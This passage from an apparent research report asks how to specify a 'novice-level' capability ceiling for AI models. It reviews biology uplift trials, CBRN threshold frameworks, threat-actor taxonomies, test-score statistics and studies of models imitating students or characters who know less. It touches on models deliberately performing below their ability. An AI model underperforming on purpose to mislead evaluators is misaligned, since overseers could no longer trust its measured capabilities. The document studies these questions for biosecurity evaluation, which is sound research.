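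The steps the model inferred from the conversations narrowed the gap between novices and experts by more than the experts' own guidance did. So a model can sometimes give a better description of what experts do than the experts can. However, GPT-4o also did the scoring and might have favoured advice it had written, though experienced human tutors rated a sample as a check. Because a tutor's reply is itself text, the result shows that a model can articulate some tacit knowledge about what to write, but it provides little evidence about manual skills.

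### Two studies of novices with AI help

Two studies from February 2026 tested how much AI helps beginners in biology by comparing people who could use leading models from mid-2025 with people who had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial in which participants spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) gives the detailed results of the Scale Labs study, in which participants worked on a computer, answering difficult questions and writing code.

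| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Laboratory, up to 39 four-hour sessions | Computer, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Meaning of "novice" | At most two weeks of hands-on experience with certain laboratory techniques | Little or no experience of complex biological experiments |
| Main measure | Completing all three core tasks | Accuracy across eight sets of tasks |
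| Internet only | 6.6% | About 5% |
| With models | 5.2% | Just over 17% |

In the laboratory, five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the core tasks, compared with four of the 77 who also had models. That difference could easily be chance (P = 0.759). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant, and tended to get further before failing. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have lowered people's chances somewhat or more than doubled them.

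The trial was too small to settle the question because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result still makes a very large effect unlikely, and it surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions.

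The computer study found a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", but this figure appears to be a ratio of odds rather than of accuracies. Accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The corresponding odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, and 0.17/0.83, or about 0.205. Their ratio is 3.9, which is close to 4.16 given rounding. The improvement is still big, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) is well above 1.

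Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, and expert virologists scored about 22%. The comparison with experts is not entirely fair, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the researchers describe the novices as having "ample time".

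The study had other limits. Only ten people, all from non-scientific backgrounds, did the written tests, and they alternated between working with and without models. The 47 people who did the coding and longer problems had scientific or technical backgrounds and typically did one task each. Some participants had tested language models before, so they may have been better than most beginners at using them.

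The models' advantage disappeared on one set of tasks, where novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Everyone had received the key published paper, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this left participants to interpret information rather than find it. If so, the models mainly help people find the right knowledge. But the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for these tasks, so the result may not mean much.

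### Why were the results so different?

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review both studies in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and warn against directly comparing estimates of uplift from such different settings. The two studies also used different kinds of novices. Half of the laboratory participants were studying or had studied biological sciences, so many were new to laboratory work but not to textbook biology. In the computer study, people from fields such as English and philosophy took the written tests.

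The contrast still fits what Collins found. A novice working on a computer can often hand in what the model wrote, but in a laboratory someone has to carry out the advice and notice when something has gone wrong. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they needed to see things done. On the one task where the researchers could check, the people who used models most were not clearly more successful.

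But the trial also gives a reason to doubt that tacit knowledge is always a high barrier. The researchers had expected cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing in the laboratory) to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor. Yet 55.3% of participants with only the internet managed it, compared with 68.8% of those with models. Experts had overestimated how much this task depends on a teacher, and they may have overestimated it for other tasks too.

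It's unclear whether the trial overstates or understates the help people would get in real life. Both groups had an easier task because they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But one of the trial's authors, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), notes that people may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and that others may build tools that make a model more useful. The models in the trial are also well over a year old, and current ones are much stronger.

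### What can "novice" mean for a model with no hands?

A tennis coach with a broken arm can't serve, but is still an expert at teaching people to serve. Similarly, a text model has no manual skill to compare with a beginner's, but we can ask whether it explains a technique as a beginner would, or whether it can work out from a description why someone's attempt failed.

A novice level can therefore apply to what a model knows, how it recognises what type of problem it faces, how well it diagnoses mistakes, and what relational tacit knowledge it has, such as knowing to keep a lead short. This last part would be easy to miss, because a model could do badly on textbook questions but still give the kind of practical tip that a laser builder once had to visit another laboratory to learn.

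Some signs that a person is a novice are less informative about a model. A pupil who solves an equation slowly, reciting the rule at every step, probably hasn't yet turned the rule into a skill. A model that writes out every step may just have learned to present its work that way, and a fast answer doesn't show mastery. A model's mistakes are probably a better guide to its skill than its speed or style.

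Other limits belong only to the person using the model. A beginner may have clumsy hands, ask the wrong questions or fail to notice bad advice. These limits reduce uplift without making the model less expert. In the computer study, models alone often beat novices using them. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. So the small effect in the laboratory trial doesn't show that mid-2025 models were at novice level. Uplift studies, including Amazon's, measure the person and the model together, while a novice ceiling applies to the model alone.

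A model doesn't need hands to attack a computer. It can write code, run it, read the error message and try again, so it can have the procedural skill itself as well as describe it. The same is true of algebra and chess. A novice ceiling in these domains would have to limit what the model can do as well as what it can explain.

Automation is also shifting the line between the two kinds of domain. Chan and colleagues describe Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to design and run chemical reactions on automated equipment, and BioMARS, which used a two-armed robot to grow cells about as well as people did by hand. If a model were connected to equipment like this, the user's clumsiness would matter much less, and a low result from a trial of human beginners would be a poor measure of what the model could do.

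## How could a novice level be specified?

Researchers can define novices by their schooling, their test scores, an estimate of ability based on their answers, or a description of what they know and how they go wrong. The word "beginner" in chess can similarly mean someone who learned the rules last month, has a low rating, or keeps missing simple threats. These traits usually go together, but a person can play for thirty years without getting good, and a talented child can become a tough opponent within months.

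### Schooling and experience

Safety frameworks mostly describe novices by background. Anthropic, for example, mentions an undergraduate science degree. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, give a much more detailed definition of this kind in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They wanted to study people with a little technical training, so they set a minimum and a maximum background for each type of weapon.

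| Domain | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One completed college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished major or minor in chemistry or a related field |
| Biological | One completed college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science | An unfinished major or minor in biology or a related field |
| Radiological | One completed college-level course that covers radiation | An unfinished major or minor in physics or a related field, with some coursework on radiation or nuclear topics |
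| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science |

College-level classes taken at high school count towards the minimum. Courses in anatomy, nutrition or ecology don't count for the biological domain.

Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no training because they thought such people couldn't act on a model's advice and would face obstacles at every stage, however good the model was. They made an exception for the nuclear domain, where they judged that people with a little training are no better placed than people with none because an introductory course in nuclear physics teaches little about weapons design.

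They excluded people with more training because safety frameworks mostly focus on whether a model enables people who weren't already a threat. They also argue that including experts would inflate the measured uplift. The second reason is less convincing, because a comparison group of experts would have the same skills, so the difference between the groups would still come from the model.

Their own study confirmed material uplift, defined as a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the rating scale, only in the radiological domain. After Amazon changed the model's training and filters, it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

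A definition by schooling is easy to state in advance and fairly easy to check. More than 2,000 people registered for the study, and the researchers vetted them all by hand. But someone who took one biology class at seventeen and someone a few weeks away from a biology degree would both qualify as novices, although the second probably knows far more.

A bigger problem is that a model has no schooling. The closest equivalent is training a model only on primary-school-level text, as the developers of *LittleLearner* did. For other models, a level of schooling can only be used to identify the people whose performance the model should match. *PS$^2$* (2026), which describes a method for simulating students of different proficiency, sets up the problem this way. Researchers describe each level in words or by test scores, collect answers from real students at that level, and measure how closely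 the simulated student's answers match them. So "a first-year biology student" doesn't specify much until someone has given first-year biology students the same questions as the model.

### Tiers of prior knowledge

Developers' descriptions of novices are often vaguer than Amazon's. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* collects every description of potential attackers from twelve developers' safety policies as of April 2026. The technology company G42 refers to an "individual with only introductory biology experience", which is reasonably clear. Meta refers to "low and moderate skill actors", which leaves unclear where low skill ends and moderate skill begins. Several policies don't describe potential attackers at all.

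The taxonomy replaces such phrases with six attributes. One is prior knowledge of the domain, and the others are skill with AI, organisation, equipment, money and time. Prior knowledge has five tiers:

| Tier | Name | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Uninformed | Has no relevant knowledge |
| P2 | Aware | Knows the concepts and can follow a protocol |
| P3 | Educated | Has some specific expertise and can plan an approach |
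| P4 | Skilled | Works and solves problems independently |
| P5 | Authoritative | Has an intuitive mastery of the field and innovates |

The tiers draw on the Dreyfus stages, Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's division of people into novices, sub-experts and experts. In her scheme, a novice has a general education but no specific or practical expertise, while a sub-expert has advanced theoretical knowledge but has never worked on weapons. The scheme accounts for practical experience, which a list of courses leaves out, and two people with the same degree may differ greatly in whether they can make an experiment work.

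Keeping the attributes separate also preserves differences that a phrase like "moderately skilled" would hide. For example, someone who builds complex AI systems but has never studied biology would be near the top on one attribute and at the bottom on another. In one of the taxonomy's worked profiles, a hypothetical attacker with graduate training in microbiology reaches only P3. The taxonomy suggests that a study of this person's uplift should recruit people with real expertise, such as doctoral or postdoctoral researchers, because second-year undergraduates would be a poor substitute.

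None of the tiers is called "novice", so a developer would still have to choose one. Amazon's participants would mostly be P2, since the minimum rules out P1 in three of the four domains, but a student near the end of a degree might be P3. The tiers also inherit a weakness from the Dreyfus stages, because there is little evidence that people pass through separate stages. Whether someone "can follow a protocol" depends heavily on the protocol.

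A person's level also varies by topic. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) use the five Dreyfus stages to label chatbot users separately for each question, because a doctoral student in computer science may be a novice in physics. When they asked GPT-4o to judge the level from the question alone, its judgements often changed between runs. This isn't surprising, since anyone can copy a technical question from a website.

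### Test scores

Unlike schooling, a test score can apply to both a person and a model. The Force Concept Inventory, a test of basic mechanics, shows how much a score depends on its context. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018) describes the test as 30 five-option questions, with common misconceptions among the wrong answers. *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory* (2019) reports scores from more than 4,500 sets of answers collected before a calculus-based mechanics course at an American university and a similar number collected after it.

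Before the course, men averaged 43% and women 32%. Afterwards, men averaged 73% and women 65%. A student who scored 55% would have been above both averages at the start and below both at the end. A developer who defines a novice by percentile, the share of a group that a person outscores, therefore has to name the group and say when its members took the test for the definition to be meaningful.

A raw percentage depends just as much on the questions. Requiring a model to score below 40% would keep it near these students' starting level in mechanics but allow it to beat expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

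The results also show that schooling doesn't determine a score, since men and women starting the same course differed by 11 percentage points on average. The averages alone can't show whether the gap came from their earlier education, the questions or something else.

Finally, a score measures only what is on the test. Hong and colleagues warn that a model's high scores on knowledge tests may overestimate how much it helps people in a laboratory.

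### Why guessing is a different target

Most novices know something, so a model that scores no better than random guessing would not perform like a typical novice, even if that target seems the safest. Guessing every answer on the Force Concept Inventory gives an average score of 20%, or 6 of 30 questions. Students about to start the mechanics course averaged about 40%, or 12 questions, a score that only about one guesser in a hundred would reach.

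A developer who pushed a model's score down to chance would therefore be aiming below the level of these beginners. Researchers who removed knowledge from Qwen3.5 brought its score on a multiple-choice biology test most of the way down to chance. Chance is probably below novice level on that test too, since a first-year biology student would presumably know some of the answers.

Novices can also score the same as guessers but choose different wrong answers. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, imagine a class of 20 students answering a question with five options. Four students choose the right answer, the 20% expected from guessing. The other 16 may well be guessing if they are spread evenly over the four wrong answers, but they probably share a misconception if they all choose the same one. Counting only correct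 answers can't distinguish these two cases.

Diener and colleagues measure the difference using entropy, a quantity from information theory that is higher when choices are more evenly spread. If pᵢ is the share of the class that chose wrong answer i, the entropy of the wrong answers is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

In the class that spread its wrong answers evenly, each of the four wrong answers has a share of 0.2 and contributes about 0.46 to H, so H is about 1.86. In the class that agreed on one wrong answer, that answer has a share of 0.8, and H is about 0.26.

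They then applied the method to real answers to a standard mechanics test. On the low-scoring questions where wrong answers were most concentrated, most of the wrong answers matched a misconception that other researchers had documented in interviews. Physics students' mistakes are therefore often predictable.

Even so, a common mistake isn't always most common among the weakest students. *Replicating analyses of item response curves* (2021) plots how 6,584 American students answered a mechanics question against their total scores on the test. The most common wrong answer fits the belief that the total force on an object is proportional to its velocity. Students with middling scores chose it most often, so a beginner who starts to make this mistake may be improving. Anyone specifying that a model should "make the usual mistakes" would therefore have to state which mistakes, and at what stage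 of learning.

Some instructions for simulated students leave out what the students believe when they are wrong. One prompt in *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) instructs a model to answer as a student with an ability label such as "Deficient", "Basic" or "Exemplary". It describes the weakest students as people who might get the answer right by chance, which indicates only roughly how often they are right.

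### An ability parameter

A percentage score mixes together how able the person is and how hard the questions are. Item response theory, the statistics of test scores, separates the two. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which puts people and questions on the same scale. If a person has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

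When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

Suppose that a pupil has an ability of −1 and attempts three mathematics questions. The difficulties below are invented for the example.

| Question | Difficulty (b) | θ − b | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 35 | −2 | 1 | 73% |
| Solve 3x + 5 = 20 | 0 | −1 | 27% |
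| Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 | 2 | −3 | 5% |

For the addition, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance is 1/1.37, or 73%.

On a test with ten questions of each kind, the pupil would get about 7.3 + 2.7 + 0.5 = 10.5 right on average, or 35%. If the teacher replaced the quadratics with ten more additions, she would get about 17.3 right, or 58%, without having learned anything. The main advantage of using her ability parameter is that it would stay at −1.

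An ability parameter also helps to determine how often a novice model may do better than expected. The pupil has a 5% chance of solving a quadratic, so one correct solution wouldn't show that she is above her level. If she solved half the quadratics she tried, that would be strong evidence that she is.

Chess ratings work in much the same way. A player's expected result depends on the difference between their rating and their opponent's, and one point on the Rasch scale corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

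To estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions, researchers need to know how each person answered each question. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), in which researchers had language models play pupils of varying skill to predict how hard mathematics questions are, notes that class averages are not enough to separate the difficulty of the questions from the ability of the people answering them. The zero on the ability scale is arbitrary. Researchers often set it at the average of the people they tested, so −1 in a class of ten-year-olds is a much lower ability than −1 in a class of engineering students.

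Specifying a novice level with an ability parameter therefore still requires a group of people whose training is known. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) uses school grades to define such groups, and an item response model to relate a language model's performance to that of pupils in a given grade.

Researchers have used the ability parameter as a target as well as a measurement. In *SMART* (2025), they wanted to predict how hard questions are, so they trained a language model to reproduce real students' answers, given the question and each student's ability. They then trained it to prefer responses whose scores were more likely for a student of that ability. The same model imitates students at every level, so specifying an ability of −1 determines which level it imitates but doesn't limit what it can do.

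The Rasch model has no place for guessing. Its chance of success falls towards zero as questions get harder, but someone who guesses on a question with four options is right 25% of the time. Longer formulas add a guessing parameter, c:

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

If c is 0.25, the pupil's chance on a multiple-choice version of the quadratic rises from 5% to 29%. However, Diener and colleagues cite work by Han showing that estimates of c are often biased and unstable.

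A more serious limitation is that a single number can't represent what a person knows. In the Rasch model, two people who get the same number of questions right on the same test receive the same ability estimate, regardless of which ones they got right. A physicist who had lost a random half of his knowledge could get the same estimate as a first-year student. Fit statistics, which measure how unusual a pattern of answers is, might distinguish the two. Models with several ability parameters reduce this problem, but they don't describe the mistakes a person makes.

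### A description of what the learner knows

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* that developers of simulated students should describe the student's knowledge directly. They worry about the competence paradox, in which a broadly capable model has difficulty behaving like someone who knows only part of what it knows. A model playing a weak student may make mistakes that look like an expert's slips.

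One proposal is that developers provide an Epistemic State Specification. It should list the concepts, strategies, ways of representing a problem and other resources the student can use at a given moment. It should also explain where the student's systematic errors come from, and whether and how the student learns.

For example, a pupil might know how to subtract single digits but not how to borrow. In each column, she subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, so she thinks 52 − 38 is 26 (5 − 3 = 2 and 8 − 2 = 6). A specification would include what she can do, this faulty rule, and whether she would drop it after a teacher explained borrowing.

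Yuan and colleagues set three requirements for a simulated student. Fidelity of error means the student applies a misconception consistently wherever it is relevant, so this pupil should also say that 71 − 46 is 35. Epistemic consistency means her mistakes and explanations follow from the stated limits on her knowledge, and stay the same when someone rewords the question or continues the conversation. Boundary of competence means she otherwise performs at her own level. She should get 58 − 32 right, because it needs no borrowing. But she shouldn't solve 52 − 38 by working out that 2 − 8 is −6 and taking 6 from 20, because she hasn't learned about negative numbers.

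They also define five levels of specification. The examples in the last column apply them to the subtraction pupil.

| Level | Name | What the developer specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Unspecified | Nothing definite | "Act like a weak pupil" |
| E1 | Static bounded | A fixed set of knowledge, skills or errors | She can't borrow |
| E2 | Curriculum-indexed | Knowledge that changes with an outside marker of progress | She can borrow once the class reaches chapter six |
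| E3 | Misconception-structured | Explicit misconceptions or faulty procedures that cause the errors | She takes the smaller digit from the larger |
| E4 | Calibrated or learned | Knowledge and learning fitted to data from real students | She makes this error, and grows out of it, as often as real pupils do |

The levels describe how well the developer has specified the student, not how much the student knows, so a simulated professor could be at E4 and a simulated six-year-old at E0.

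To claim a level, a developer must meet the criteria for every level from E1 up to that one. At E1, they must name what the student doesn't know and where the system enforces that limit. At E3, they must list the misconceptions, identify what produces the errors, and show that the student makes similar errors on similar problems. Other people can test these claims, which makes them an improvement on "student level".

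But under the cumulative rule, a student with fixed misconceptions couldn't be at E3, because E2 requires the student's knowledge to change over time. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless place a system called Generative Students at E3. It lists the concepts that each simulated student has mastered, doesn't know or confuses, and they describe no way for this list to change. The scale was designed for classrooms, where people want students to learn, but a novice ceiling would presumably be fixed, since a model that became more expert whenever a user taught it something would no longer be at novice level.

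Realistic mistakes also matter less for a novice ceiling than for a simulated student. A trainee teacher needs a simulated pupil to make them, but preventing misuse depends much more on the model not using knowledge beyond its limit. The most relevant requirement is therefore the part of the boundary of competence that rules out expert shortcuts.

The main practical difficulty is the length of the specification. Subtraction involves a few skills and a fairly small number of common mistakes, but a first-year biology student knows thousands of things, some of which she couldn't put into words. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their work is theoretical, that they haven't tested whether such specifications work, and that what real models know often has no clear boundary.

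A detailed knowledge profile can still describe the wrong kind of person. To create simulated users, Cao and Huang had GPT-5 map out the knowledge needed to answer a question, then hid random parts of the map, hiding more for novices than for experts. This specification is clear, but it describes someone with random gaps, and the evidence from physics suggests that real beginners see the problem differently.

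### When the definitions disagree

These definitions can give different results for the same person, such as the medievalist in Wineburg's history study. He was an expert in history by schooling, though not in American history. He ranked below some of the high-school students by quiz score, or by an ability parameter estimated from the same answers. Only a knowledge profile would show both the facts he didn't know and his skill with documents.

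Zhang and colleagues' study of biology tasks has a similar mismatch. The participants with AI help were novices by background but outscored experts on most benchmarks that allowed a comparison.

Even the best-known novices in the research might not count as novices under other definitions. The eight undergraduates in the physics sorting study by Chi and colleagues had already completed a semester of mechanics. If Amazon's rule for chemistry and biology applied to mechanics, they would have just enough training to qualify, and someone who had never studied mechanics would have too little. The fourth-year student whom Chi and colleagues called an advanced novice already sorted problems partly by physical law. He would also qualify, because he hadn't finished his degree.

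Students like these might not look like beginners by their scores. The students in the Force Concept Inventory data averaged about 71% after their mechanics course, although they took it decades later at a different university. Mason and Singh (2016), in *Using Categorization of Problems as an Instructional Tool*, described many students in a calculus-based course as "far from being 'novices'" at sorting mechanics problems, because their results overlapped so much with those of doctoral students.

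Some of the disagreement comes from how much of a subject the word "novice" covers. Mason and Singh point out that introductory mechanics is a very small part of physics, so a student may be able to do some expert-like things in it after one semester. They compare this to learning a foreign language, where someone can master the alphabet quickly but needs far longer for the literature. A first-year biology student might likewise be very good at working out how traits are inherited but know almost nothing about protein chemistry. A model held to her average level across biology would do worse than she does on inheritance and better than she does on protein chemistry.

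## Can a capable model act as a novice when asked?

Once a developer has described a beginner, the easiest approach is to give the description to a capable model and ask it to play the part. Education researchers already simulate pupils this way so that trainee teachers can practise and companies can test AI tutors. Their experiments, and similar ones on role-play and forecasting, show that a capable model can easily sound like a beginner but usually performs much better than one.

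### The competence paradox

Yuan and colleagues give two reasons for the competence paradox. A model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so its expert knowledge still shapes its answers when it plays someone who never learned the method. Developers also train models to be helpful and correct their own mistakes, but a convincing weak pupil has to leave many mistakes uncorrected.

For example, a model playing a pupil who can't borrow in subtraction has to keep avoiding a method that appeared in many textbooks in its training data. If it borrows correctly even once, the pupil will seem to understand borrowing.

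People have similar trouble setting aside what they know when they think about someone who knows less. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. Singh's graduate students had this trouble when they tried to sort physics problems as beginners would.

None of this shows how serious the difficulty is, since a capable player can perform badly on purpose, as when a strong chess player deliberately loses to a child. In 2024, Milička and colleagues claimed that language models can "downplay their cognitive abilities" to fit a character. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) calls this wording a shortcut and instead describes the model as simulating characters with various abilities. On either description, researchers can test whether the character performs at its intended level.

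### A reading test for ten-year-olds

Balog and Bakken (2026) ran one of the clearest tests in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*. They had answers to questions about short texts from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. They then told six models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would, and added that the student might not always be right.

The pupils in the main comparison group got 68.7% of the questions right on average, while the models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Some of the pupils were younger or older than the fifth-grader in the instruction, but fifth grade is the middle of the range, so the age difference probably explains little of the gap.

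Balog and Bakken also compared how the scores were spread, using a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is 0 when two groups have the same share of people at every score, and it grows as the groups overlap less. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the two groups with score i, and mᵢ is the average of pᵢ and qᵢ, the usual formula is

D = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ).

The invented example below has only three possible scores.

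| | Pupils | Models | Guessers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share scoring 30% | 20% | 0% | 70% |
| Share scoring 60% | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| Share scoring 90% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| Average score | 66% | 90% | 39% |
| Divergence from pupils | 0 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

For the models, the averaged shares are 10%, 20% and 70%. The two sums are 0.28 and 0.51, and half their total is 0.40. The models' average is 24 points from the pupils' average, while the guessers' is 27 points away, but the models' divergence is higher because they all have the same score.

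The real data showed a similar pattern. Random guessing averaged 37.8%, further from the pupils' average than any model's score. But its divergence was lower, at 0.518, compared with 0.634 to 0.773 for the models. Guessers' scores varied and overlapped with those of weaker pupils, while the models' scores bunched near the top. The divergence between two halves of the real pupil group was only 0.006.

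The comparison is a little unfair to the models because Balog and Bakken asked for a typical pupil every time, and even a perfect imitation of that pupil would have varied less than a real population. But a typical pupil wouldn't score 96%, so this doesn't explain the gap in averages.

When two models were told to act as a below-average student, one mostly ignored the instruction. The other complied but still didn't reproduce the real pupils' spread of scores. Randomly changing right answers to wrong ones necessarily lowered the average to the real pupils' level, but the simulated pupils' mistakes were then almost unrelated to how hard the questions were.

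A limit on memory worked much better. The model read the text and wrote down at most four facts. The system then removed the text, and the model had to answer from those facts alone. This cut the gap in average score from 27–30 percentage points to 3–13. Keeping random facts worked about as well as keeping the most important ones, so the improvement came mainly from the limit itself.

A model can roughly match the average score of ten-year-olds without finding the same questions hard. Even for these simulated pupils, success rates on each question had a correlation of between 0.22 and 0.38 with those of the real pupils, compared with 0.90 between the two halves of the real pupils. Random guessing gave a correlation of 0.41, probably because questions that ask for several ticked boxes are hard for guessers and children alike.

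### Thinking aloud and holding on to a mistake

Beginners also reason differently from experts, though their answers alone may not show this. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used 630 remarks that ten university students had made while solving chemistry problems. The students were only loosely novices, since they rated their experience with this type of problem as moderate. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice student and supply the next remark.

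The students' remarks were often short and fragmentary. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model gave a complete solution in several steps. Its remarks were longer than the students' and followed much more closely from what came before. This difference doubled when the researchers gave the model more context, including the problem and the tutor's feedback, apparently because the added information gave it more to solve.

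The model also overestimated the students. They got about 36% of the steps right, but the model's predictions averaged 69%, or 83% with the extra context. Its predictions were closer when it could choose only right or wrong (42% and 56%). In every version, it was barely better than chance at predicting which steps a student would get right. Borchers and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions minimal, so a detailed description of how novices think might have helped.

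A teacher's feedback gives a sharper test. Consider the pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. If the teacher explains borrowing, she may well correct her answer. If the teacher warns her about a different mistake, or only tells her that she is wrong, she has no new reason to get it right. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, turned this into a score:

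S = T − ½(M + G).

T is how often the simulated pupil switches to the correct answer after relevant feedback. M is how often it switches after feedback about a different mistake, and G is how often it switches after hearing only that its answer is wrong. A pupil that switched only after relevant feedback would score 1.

The seven models tested scored close to 0. On a set of arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched to the correct answer 91% of the time after relevant feedback, 89% after irrelevant feedback and 73% after being told only that its answer was wrong, for a score of 0.10. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, scored 0.01. Encouraging the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference. The models seem to have treated any correction as a cue to solve the problem properly.

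However, the instructions gave the models the pupil's wrong answer without naming the misconception behind it. A model that couldn't work out the misconception couldn't apply it, so models may do better with a full description than they did in this test.

Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils, each with a profile of the child's knowledge, misconceptions and reasoning. They examined 3,339 remarks from 130 conversations with real teachers, covering first-grade addition, third-grade subtraction and fifth-grade science. In subtraction, 67% of the departures from the profile involved knowledge or methods the child shouldn't have had, compared with 55% in science and 37% in addition. Less often, the simulated child noticed its own misconception or learned from the teacher when it wasn't supposed to.

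The researchers chose only conversations in which someone had already found a departure, so these percentages don't measure how often simulated pupils fail. The two kinds of excess competence together made up at most 44% of departures, so most were of some other kind.

Xu and colleagues then asked several models the teachers' questions that had caused trouble earlier. With GPT-5.3-chat, which was used in the original subtraction and science conversations, the simulated subtraction pupil broke its profile 62% of the time when given the question alone, and 70% to 90% when the question came with a conversation. For the science pupil, the rate rose from 22% to between 33% and 47%. A short quiz could therefore make a simulated novice look more reliable than it would be in a long exchange.

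### Characters who know too much

Role-play allows a cleaner test, because researchers can control what a character is supposed to know. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) uses scenes in which a model plays a game character who can't understand or hear something that others say. For instance, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion asks the character, who knows no Spanish, what they said. The model's instructions include the Spanish sentence and the languages the character knows.

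Each scene had a twin with a different object and place. A character could name the right details by luck, so Zhang subtracted the rate at which characters named the twin's details. Across 11 open-weight models, the difference was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear.

When Zhang asked them separately, most of these models could correctly state what the character could perceive. But they used the hidden fact just as often in the scenes where they answered correctly. One character remarked, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying", and then mentioned the parking lot.

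The leading proprietary models did far better. Leakage stayed at or below 1 percentage point in the main tests for GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, and below 6 for Claude Opus 5.5. These models still reported what the character was allowed to know, so they weren't just withholding everything. This is the best evidence that a capable model can play a character with less knowledge than it has. When the instructions only listed the character's languages, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked in 26% of cases after subtracting guesses, but in 3% when it reasoned for longer.

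Even good behaviour could depend on details that shouldn't matter. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 percentage points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene information. Changing the instructions, layout, character description and question together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points, though four of the six proprietary models stayed at or below 1. None of these changes was meant to make the model misbehave.

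The reliable remedy was to give the model only what the character could observe. In a second set of scenes, this reduced the leak in the downloadable models from 61 percentage points to zero without making characters forget what they were allowed to know. Like the memory limit in the reading test, this remedy works by taking information away from the model.

A model's knowledge can also affect a character's opinions even when the character doesn't claim to have that knowledge. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models played survey respondents and rated obscure products and organisations. Each real item was paired with an invented one, such as psyllium husk with "Psyllyer humb". Respondents who were told they had never heard of a real item never claimed to know it when asked. But under the same instruction, they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points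 higher than the invented counterparts on a seven-point scale.

This is weaker evidence than Zhang's because there was no human comparison, and a person who had never heard of either product might also prefer the one whose name contains an ordinary English word. Lee and colleagues screened the invented names to limit this problem but couldn't rule it out. However, familiar-sounding names can't easily explain why respondents rated household chemicals with a bad record 0.57 points below their invented counterparts. The effect was also modest. In a related comparison, uninformed respondents gave well-regarded real items 3.89 on average and invented ones 3.37, while a respondent playing an expert gave 5.51, so most of the expert's enthusiasm did not carry over to the uninformed ratings.

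### Pretending not to know the future

Forecasting lets researchers compare pretended ignorance with real ignorance. A model trained on text up to the end of 2024 has data on who won that year's American presidential election, but not on what happened in 2026. If it could set its knowledge aside, it should forecast the election about as well as it forecasts events that are not in its training data.

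*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) tested nine models on just over 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some questions were settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only what was known before 1 January 2023.

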